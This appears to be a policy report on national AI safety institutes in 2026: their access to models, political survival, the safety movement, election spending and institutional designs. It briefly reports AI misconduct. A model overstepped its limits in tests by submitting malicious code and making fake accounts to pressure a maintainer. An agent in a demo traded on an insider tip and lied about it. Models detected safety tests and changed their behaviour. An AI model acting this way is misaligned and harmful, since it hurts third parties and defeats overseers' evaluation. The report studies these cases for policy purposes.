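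The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying behind the scenes (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Kommersant gives the same explanation but relies on the Telegraph story. The British government was vaguer, announcing on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

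Narayan's lobbying may well have worked, but the reversal has other possible explanations. The White House had asked only to go first, so some of the delay would have ended anyway once American agencies finished their tests. The administration was also becoming more willing to oversee AI. It had set up its Super Intelligence Force the week before the reversal, and on 9 October the Force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The failure British officials had expected in June suggests that a minister's request alone was not always enough.

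None of these accounts mentions campaigners helping to restore access. They might have helped without the press noticing, but governments and companies took all the known steps. Newspapers and an opposition leader made the loss public without the help of a mass movement, and this may have encouraged British ministers to press harder.

A British movement could probably also have done little directly. Its members cannot vote in American elections, and the White House had little reason to fear a protest in London. The movement could have pressed the companies, several of which have British offices, but a company would probably worry more about offending its own government. An American movement, or one active in both countries, would have had better options.

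A hostile minister can take away a women's policy agency's money and staff, but a foreign government cannot normally stop it from studying women's pay. The British institute depends on its own ministers, on the companies and on the government of the country where they are based. Support at home can protect it only from the ministers. A British law giving the institute a right of access would strengthen its position with the companies, though the White House could still tell them not to comply.

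### Its standing in late 2026

Once access returned, the government gave the institute more to do. On 12 October it announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It also said it would consider adding protection against loss of control to the rules under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In addition, it would look for ways to identify and report near misses.

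In a speech that day, Narayan compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little with nobody to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is generous to the present government, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while the institute's staff need an invitation.

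On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

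Burnham quoted the letter to the parliamentary committee the next day. He called for an international agreement based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and AI that serves the public. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss. The government's recent budget had put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI, though the money was also to fund cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

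The two officials' letter clearly influenced the government, but Burnham said that the position also came from conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of whose staff were worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one suspected case had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. The institute was therefore advising a prime minister who already had strong reasons to listen. Its influence on companies is less certain, because they can still release a model whatever the institute finds.

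### Whether it can publish unwelcome findings

The institute did disclose an embarrassing incident in its own work. During its cybersecurity tests in July, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report and then, on 23 October, an analysis of why the model behaved this way (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

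The analysis reflected badly on both the institute's security and Anthropic's model, and the institute published it less than two weeks after regaining access to unreleased models. This suggests that the institute was willing to criticise a company despite the risk of losing access. But Anthropic had published its own analysis, so the institute was not revealing anything the company wanted to keep secret.

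The directors' November letter, which The Straits Times quoted, was also bad news for the companies because it cast doubt on current safety techniques. The American institute seems very unlikely to have published such a warning in the same month, given its instructions.

These publications are some evidence that the institute is independent. They are awkward for AI companies, but only the incident report is awkward for any part of the British state. The November letter was useful to Burnham, who asked the institute to publish it. A published finding that an AI system was unsafe for the government departments that had just started using it would be stronger evidence, especially if ministers had praised the system in public.

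Outsiders also cannot tell how much the institute holds back. AISI says it does not publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is too sensitive. The companies may limit what evaluators publish, too. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

On the four measures, the British institute has survived, kept most of its safety mandate, influenced ministers and published some unwelcome findings. It did so with supporters in both main parties and a government that wanted its advice.

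### Other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several have been through a change of national leader. South Korea's is the most useful comparison, because the presidency passed to a different party.

The Korean institute opened in November 2024, a week before President Yoon declared martial law. In December, the National Assembly passed an AI law that allows the science minister to run such an institute. The opposition Democratic Party, which had a majority in the Assembly, supported the law. Its candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June 2025, so the new government inherited an institute that its own party had voted to authorize. In Canada and Japan, by contrast, the same party stayed in power when the prime minister changed.

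| Institute | Legal basis | Change of leader | Outcome | Domestic advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | No statute | Sunak (Conservative) to Starmer (Labour) | Kept, then renamed with a narrower remit | Experts and small campaign groups |
| Britain, 2026 | No statute | Starmer to Burnham (both Labour) | Kept and given more to do | Experts and campaign groups, with rising public concern |
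| United States, 2025 | No statute | Biden (Democrat) to Trump (Republican) | Kept and renamed twice, but sidelined | Companies, think tanks and non-profits |
| South Korea, 2025 | A law permits it | Yoon (conservative) to Lee (Democratic Party) | Still open at the end of 2025 | No mass movement |
| Canada, 2025 | No statute | Trudeau to Carney (both Liberal) | Still open at the end of 2025 | No mass movement |
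| Japan, 2024 and 2025 | No statute of its own | Kishida to Ishiba to Takaichi (all Liberal Democrats) | Still open at the end of 2025 | No mass movement |

All five institutes outlasted the leaders who founded them, so survival without a mass movement seems to be normal, at least in the first few years. But none had a mass movement, so the table cannot show whether one would have helped. For Canada and Japan, the table shows little beyond survival, and an office can stay open while its budget and mandate shrink.

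The institutes differ more in whether their new governments supported them. Only the American institute passed to a president who had set out to undo the previous government's AI policy, and it fared worst. The British and Korean institutes passed to parties that already supported their work. Most of these cases therefore test whether an institute can survive an ordinary change of leader, and only the American case tests whether it can keep its mandate and voice under a government hostile to the policy behind it.

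## How large and how independent the AI safety movement is

By late 2026, campaigners for slower AI development had public opinion on their side and tens of millions of dollars to spend on elections, but few people came to their protests. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull The Plug UK led a march of hundreds through central London.

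Voters, campaign funds and protest groups could each help an institute in different ways. A voter who worries about AI but belongs to no group will probably never hear that a minister has left the director's post empty. A campaign fund can put pressure on legislators at election time. Only a group with active members can keep writing letters about a budget or an overdue report between elections.

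### Members, staff and turnout

Some American protests have been tiny. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people rallied outside the business technology conference in September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that activists gathered there in October, as part of a nationwide protest, to call for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

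The movement's committed core is much smaller than the crowd at a large rally. *One year of PauseAI UK* counts about 20 people who gave the British chapter more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. It estimates that, with the money and staff the chapter had then, its chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world was roughly 20%.

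Miller, the chapter's director, put the cost of all its staff and activities at only about £100,000 a year. PauseAI's international organisation had paid for everything but could do so only until mid-2026, and the chapter had not yet found money for the months after that. The international organisation was short of specialists too. PauseAI said in its fundraising plans that it would need €600,000 before it could hire directors for campaigns, press and policy.

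Other well-known advocacy groups depend less on turnout. ControlAI lobbies legislators, Encode works on bills, and the Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Such work can reach politicians without a crowd. In September 2026, more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

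Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has attributed the small crowds partly to temperament. In an interview that Transformer quoted, she said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

All these groups are far smaller than Poland's abortion rights protests or the Sierra Club were. The Sierra Club grew under President Reagan, and AI groups might also grow if a government attacked an institute. But they would have to recruit with a handful of staff, after first persuading people that an obscure testing body was worth defending.

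### What the polls measure

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute that Transformer cited in 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

Few American voters put AI first. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected polling from the last weeks before the midterms. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, which put the subject joint nineteenth. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

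NBC's exit poll seems to contradict this, because 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. NBC also combined AI with data centres, so its 56% presumably includes people who were mainly angry about electricity bills.

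Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, thinks a small number of committed voters can be enough. He describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have swung elections despite never being top-five issues for most voters. The argument is reasonable, since 3% of American voters is several million people. But gun owners and abortion campaigners have organisations that tell members how their representative voted, while safety groups appear to have organised only a small fraction of the people who rank AI first.

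A long list of supporters does not prove organisation either. Build American AI, an industry group, claimed more than 500,000 supporters in spring 2026. Transformer found that it had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each.

### The midterm elections

In July 2025, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quoted its writer's earlier complaint that the AI safety world "keeps losing every single major policy fight". A Senate deal to block state AI laws collapsed less than a day after that complaint. By the November 2026 midterms, safety advocates had their own super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

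AI safety advocates and their allies outspent the industry through super PACs. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Gage divides the groups that wanted stricter rules into safety advocates, who worry about catastrophe, and populists, who object mainly to who controls AI.

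| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law to override state AI laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose, but won in safer seats |
| Public First (safety) | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
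| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI money toxic for candidates | All their targets lost |

Other published totals measure different things. The $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and their backers gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits, but these groups had not spent all of it. Leading the Future alone finished with more than $20 million unspent.

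Each candidate's party explains most of the table, although Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Nine of the ten people the populists targeted were Republicans. Their record of 11 defeats for 11 targets counts one Republican, Jon Husted, twice, because both groups opposed him. In one Florida district, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

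Many of the advertisements may not have been about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One network ran ads telling voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and voters in Texas that a Republican was a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with the help of such ads learns little about what voters think of AI.

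Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because an issue can matter in a few places and still have little effect on the national result.

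The clearest votes were on data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that local measures went against them in 40 of 41 places, and that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists lost jobs, rising utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI themes that candidates of both parties used. None of these themes is central to an AI safety institute's work.

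The election results could still help the American institute. Hashim expects legislators to fear the industry's campaign money less, and thinks Congress may pass a law early in 2027 that requires the government to test and approve the most powerful models, which would create a need for a body to do the testing. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to ask how the institute's mission has changed and whether it still has the capacity and independence to do its job. Representative Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). If these plans succeed, the election will have helped the institute more than an organised movement has.

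### Independence from the state, companies, donors and parties

AI safety groups are strongest on independence from the state. PauseAI's British chapter has relied on money from its parent organisation, and the American campaign networks rely on donations from companies and individuals, so a hostile minister has no grants to withdraw. South Korean women's groups that received support from the country's gender ministry were more exposed to that risk.

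Independence from AI companies is much weaker, at least among the groups with money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. By Gage's count, Anthropic had given $40 million by the election. That is nearly as much as all the safety and populist super PACs combined spent, although a non-profit can use its money for other purposes. The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts with the donations from OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen as money from companies and investors trying to shape their own regulation.

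An outside ally helps an AI safety institute most by objecting when a company obstructs its testing. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but its models are also tested by an institute. A campaign network that relied on Anthropic would have found it awkward to protest when the company released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the British institute, whereas PauseAI was free to protest. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad, when in de Simone's view all of them are in the same race to the bottom.

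Company money also gives opponents an easy line of attack. In September 2026, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off a new push for AI reform. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". His suggestion isn't evidence, but it sounds more believable because Anthropic is the largest donor to the safety side.

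The field also depends on a few donors. Its largest philanthropic funder has for years been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to one cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Anthropic's employees, who say they will give away billions, could soon become a new source of money. Transformer reported in March 2026 that much of it might go to non-profits close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many safety researchers came. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which should eventually make it easier for employees to turn their stakes into donations. This would add donors, but their fortunes would all depend on the success of one AI company.

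Europe has a broader set of funders, but they support a different kind of advocacy. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* counts 17 funding partners supporting 60 organisations in 27 countries. More than half of those organisations work on social and environmental justice.

Independence from parties is the hardest to judge, because the groups do not agree on whether they want it. PauseAI US tries to avoid taking sides. Public First set up one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and Carson's network spent money on both. According to Gage, the populists instead want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

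Since the November elections, even the networks that sought allies in both parties have mostly Democratic ones. Most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, though Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The winning Democrats it supported include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. These allies can help an institute while Democrats control Congress, but they may hurt it with a Republican president, who can see support for the institute as support for the opposition.

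### Activists inside the institutes

So far this discussion has treated the movement as something outside government. *Movement Institutions* (Bereni and Revillard, 2018) argues that research on state feminism has made the same assumption too readily. In most of that research, the movement produces demands and the women's policy agency carries them into government. Their study of feminist mobilisation in France from the 1960s onwards found that agencies could belong to both the state and the movement.

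Their first piece of evidence is the staff of the new women's rights service. When Yvette Roudy became minister in 1981, activists filled most of its posts. From the 1990s the service hired more ordinary civil servants, and several of them had their first serious contact with feminism there. Those who disliked the service's outlook tended to transfer elsewhere, while those who had adopted it kept it when they moved to other parts of government.

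The French agencies also led where the movement was slow or weak. They had taken up quotas for women on electoral lists by the mid-1970s, about two decades before quotas became a major cause for feminists outside government. When street protest faded in the 1980s, Roudy's ministry funded feminist associations and brought their leaders together several times a year. Bereni and Revillard cite Lee Ann Banaszak's similar findings from the United States, where a small group of feminist officials in the 1960s helped start the first organisations of the new women's movement.

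In France the agency sometimes kept the movement going, which complicates the argument that an agency needs a movement. It also suggests a different way to see the AI safety institutes, since many of their experts came from the field that now asks for stricter rules. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reported that alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British institute in 2025. Jade Leung helped to found GovAI and later worked at OpenAI. She became the British institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

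Some of the institutes' recruits hold views close to the campaigners'. Hashim and colleagues report that Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British institute, told a journalist in October that "we should stop AI progress now", starting with Anthropic or OpenAI stopping on its own. A campaign advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, who was the American institute's head of AI safety in July, warning that AI might cause human extinction. The advertisement shows how easily an official's opinions can become election material, though it does not mean that Christiano took part in the campaign, since campaigns can reuse public remarks.

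The French case is encouraging in one respect, because a safety researcher who joins an institute can still belong to the movement. The researcher may do more for it by persuading a colleague from the security services that loss of control is a real problem than by attending a rally. If that colleague later moves to the defence ministry, they may take the concern with them.

But an AI institute may have less freedom than the French agencies had. Bereni and Revillard attribute the agencies' activism partly to their low status, because other officials saw them as second-class bodies and left them relatively free of bureaucratic control. An institute that advises a prime minister on national security gets much closer attention. The safety experts who stayed at the American institute could not keep it publishing. People inside an agency can preserve an idea under a hostile government, but they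 cannot easily campaign against their own minister.

Researchers at AI safety institutes also have a conflict of interest that most femocrats did not. They may have worked for one of the companies whose models their institute tests, and may want to work for one later. Such links can make researchers more lenient. Researchers can also lose their jobs over them, as Collin Burns reportedly did at the American institute.

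Because of these overlaps, it is wrong to count the institute's own staff as the outside allies it needs. The independent part of the movement also looks smaller, since the field's best-known experts often work for a company, an institute or a charity that a company's staff may soon fund.

### Groups with other priorities

People in the larger backlash against AI seldom mention the institutes. Data centre opponents have the best electoral record, but an institute that tests models can do nothing about a new data centre's demand for water or electricity. Some safety advocates also do not want to ally with these opponents of AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem, and gave data centres' water use as a point of disagreement.

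Organised labour has more resources. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors both support Guardrails Alliance, but the alliance's stated aim is to make AI money politically toxic, which does not require a testing institute. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for researchers and advocates to make AI relevant to movements for economic populism and against "tech oligarchy". AI Now has paid attention to the British institute, mostly to criticise it.

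Civil rights groups had more reason to support the British institute before it dropped bias from its work. Child safety groups still have reason to support it, because it still studies criminal misuse of AI, including the creation of child abuse images. But keeping the institute does not appear to be a leading demand of the groups that campaign on these subjects in either country.

Some people who dislike the safety movement might also defend the institutes. In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Cooper (2026) mocked "strange nerds distributing imaginary stories on the internet". A critic who wants evidence instead of stories has a good reason to keep a public body that tests the models, whatever they think of a pause.

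## How institutes and civil society could work together

AI safety institutes have trouble finding allies outside government because the most committed candidates want to stop the companies that show the institutes their unreleased models. The British AI Security Institute, for example, has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, while PauseAI's British chapter organised the open letter to DeepMind's head. If the institute's staff began speaking at PauseAI rallies, DeepMind might worry that they were also sharing confidential information with the campaigners.

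Staying close to the companies is risky too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, credits the British institute with closer access than any other independent body has achieved. But it cites a warning from Araujo and colleagues that such closeness can lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, and can make officials less willing to enforce rules.

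Institutes may fear losing access more than the evidence justifies. There is no well-known case of a company cutting off an institute for working with campaigners, and the 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026 began with a request from the White House. But a cautious director may avoid campaigners without any company asking, so the fear can prevent alliances even if it is mistaken.

### What institutes give up for access

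Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute access to their latest models before release. A company that breaks this promise faces no legal penalty. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. If a refusal goes unreported, campaigners cannot protest against it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, did acknowledge the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, as Stan reported, but no rule required him to.

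Once a company grants access, the institute has to keep secrets. The AI Safety Institute (2024) explained in its early account of its methods that it kept the details confidential because companies could otherwise manipulate the tests. The American institute handles even more sensitive material. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do when they don't refuse, and some testing can take place in classified settings. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a test was hard enough.

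The institutes publish only part of what they find. In 2024 the British institute promised to release "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. The American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but a supporter who wanted to show Congress what this work had achieved could have pointed to little beyond the reports on DeepSeek.

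The bargain therefore makes an institute hard to defend. Outsiders can say that it employs good people and that testing is important, but they usually cannot name a dangerous model it made safer. The people who can are mostly officials and company employees, who have the most reason to keep quiet.

Institutes could disclose more without revealing anything dangerous. The Canadian institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of the rest, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would still withhold techniques for getting round safeguards and test questions about weapons. This would protect the public from misuse without giving companies a reason to suppress results that were merely embarrassing.

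### The contacts that exist

The largest formal channel was the American institute's consortium. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Bank of America among the founding members, but also Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, so it is unclear what the members did.

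In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI safety consortium the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. Two of its six task groups still work on safety, one on chemical and biological security and the other on the risks and impacts of AI. Existing members have to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so a group that dislikes the new aims presumably has to sign anyway or leave. New members need relevant technical capabilities, which excludes most campaign groups.

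The consortium did not noticeably protect the institute. A union or a civil rights group could have used its membership to learn what the institute did and warn others when that work changed. But without a public record, even a member's supporters could not tell whether membership achieved anything.

The British institute's contacts are more practical. At the Bletchley summit it used work by outside organisations to demonstrate what AI might do. Apollo Research, for example, put an AI agent in charge of a simulated share portfolio and had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied about it when its manager asked. Outside researchers therefore helped decide which dangers ministers saw, but as technical partners rather than representatives of the public.

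AISI also funds outside researchers through grants. This spreads expertise, but a researcher hoping for another grant may hesitate to criticise the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that the institute should not become a research funder, but their concern is that this could overstretch its technical staff.

Shared tools create less dependence. AISI had already released Inspect, and in June 2026 it made more of its testing software public with its Engineering Playbook. A non-profit can use the software to test any model it can access, and can keep using it after falling out with the institute. Rost notes that the software would also remain usable if the institute closed, but that tools are only a partial safeguard if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

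Civil society has a small place in the international network of institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name. Civil society organisations and industry leaders attended the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The network had just completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, but there is no sign that civil society groups had a vote on it. NIST (2026) mentioned representatives of industry and "other technical organizations" in its account of an earlier meeting in San Diego, and said the American institute would continue to advocate for US interests.

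All these channels favour organisations that can help with testing. They give an institute expert allies, but hardly any contact with groups that could get many people to write to a legislator.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The fullest early criticism of the bargain came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society. Its *Safety first?* appeared in May 2024, when the British AI safety institute was six months old, and described the voluntary system as "testing without teeth". It drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, academia and civil society.

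By then, three of the four leading developers had failed to give the institute the pre-release access it had requested. When the institute did get access, it could usually only prompt a model and read the answers, without seeing the training data. A company could also change a model after the test, so the results might not apply to the product people used. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that nobody can judge a model's safety in isolation, because a chatbot that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another.

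The practical problems have eased since then, as the British institute has grown from about two dozen researchers and gained access to most frontier models before release.

The AI Security Institute's legal position has not changed. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd replied by describing its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

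One technical objection has become more serious since 2024, when the worry was that developers could train a model on the test questions. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. Better access alone will not solve this, since a model may behave well only because it has detected the test.

### Applying the women's agency categories to the 2025 renaming

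The categories that the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State used for women's policy agencies can also describe an AI safety institute's part in a decision. The February 2025 decision to rename the British institute and drop its work on bias is a good test case. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that AI safety should cover the whole range of harms to people and society, so groups with that aim can take the movement's place in the comparison.

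Each label would need different evidence:

- Insider: internal papers or testimony showing that the institute argued for keeping bias in its remit, and a public debate that treated bias as part of AI safety.
- Marginal: the same evidence of support inside the institute, but a debate that ministers conducted in terms of security alone.
- Symbolic: evidence that the institute took no position and had no effect on the debate, for instance because the minister's office chose the new remit and told the staff afterwards.
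- The equivalent of a non-feminist agency: evidence that the institute itself proposed dropping the subject and persuaded ministers to describe its work as security.

The public evidence makes the "insider" classification very unlikely. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name change at a security conference in Munich. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

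Choosing between the other three labels is harder. The chair's public statement that the institute had focused on security from the start is weak evidence that it wanted the change, because the chair of a body inside Kyle's own department could hardly have contradicted him, whatever the staff had argued in private. The AI Now Institute's objection to the closer defence ties shows that outsiders disagreed, but not what the British institute's staff thought.

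The label also depends on whose goals the researcher counts. For someone who cares mainly about loss of control, the institute kept its most important work, and its staff may have been insiders who protected that work. The women's agency studies could start from a recognisable women's movement, but people who want safer AI disagree about whether bias and loss of control belong in the same campaign.

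Agencies also rate better under the old categories when they take a movement's side, but a body that measures should not decide in advance which side its results will support. In 2024 the British institute reported that chatbots and web searches often gave users broadly the same information, but that in some cases a chatbot's coaching might help someone do more harm than a search would. Campaigners would welcome only the second finding. A researcher using the old categories could count the report both for and against the movement, although the institute did its job properly in both parts.

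The categories also miss private influence. An institute that persuades a company to fix a dangerous flaw before release, and never mentions it, looks symbolic. A better record for a body that measures would include whether it tested the dangers outsiders asked about, whether it published the results regardless of whom they helped, and whether anyone acted on them. A movement can properly influence which questions an institute investigates, provided it has no say over the findings.

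### Designs that could protect an institute

Several legal and organisational designs could do some of what advocates expect a movement to do. For each design, the table lists the measure of success it would mainly protect and the people who would have to defend it.

| Design | Main measure protected | Political defenders it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Codification | Survival | Legislators, including those who vote on the budget each year |
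| Power to compel access | Influence | Ministers willing to confront AI companies |
| Duty to publish | Unwelcome findings | Parliamentary committees, journalists and campaigners |
| Independent board | Safety mandate | Legislators from more than one party |
| Civil society seats | Safety mandate | Groups with enough members to make trouble if ministers ignore them |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Unwelcome findings | Auditors, and companies that prefer neutral audits |

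Companies would probably accept codification most readily, because putting an institute into law need not change what they have to share. But a law that only established the institute would not have stopped the American institute's reviews from disappearing in 2026. The law would also have to specify what the institute must publish, and the bill before Congress would need supporters who cared about that requirement.

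Giving institutes the power to compel access would do more to solve the central problem, because they could then talk to campaigners without risking that access. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted companies to provide access to their models, training data and documentation as a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. It also wanted the government's institute and other regulators to be able to block a release. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees or levies on industry might be necessary.

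The European Union has gone part of the way toward compulsory testing. Its code of practice for complying with the AI Act expects companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). Britain has a smaller market, so a company might delay a product there rather than comply. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but not to send its best engineers to explain it. Compulsory testing would also be more contentious than voluntary testing, so this design most needs a movement to get it through a legislature.

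A duty to publish could start with a quarterly list of the models the institute had asked for, the companies that had refused and the tests it had finished, with reasons for withholding any results. None of this would help an attacker, and it would give campaigners the fixed publication schedule they need without requiring the institute to meet them or endorse their demands. But companies might stop volunteering models if every refusal became public, so the duty would work best alongside a power to compel access.

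An independent board could stop a minister from quietly rewriting the institute's mandate if the legislature, not the minister, appointed its members. But a bipartisan board could not save the Office of Technology Assessment's budget. An American board would also find it harder to stay independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies and will leave them more exposed to partisan influence.

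Giving civil society groups seats on such a board creates a problem with secrecy. Members who see confidential results cannot tell their supporters about them, while members who do not see them have little more than a place in the consortium. A hostile minister could also give the seats to friendly groups, much as a conservative coalition took the feminists' place at the EU's gender equality institute. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would avoid some of these problems by having an independent non-profit run a fund for outside assessments, with advice from both industry and civil society. Civil society members would then advise on who is qualified to test and by what methods, which they could discuss openly.

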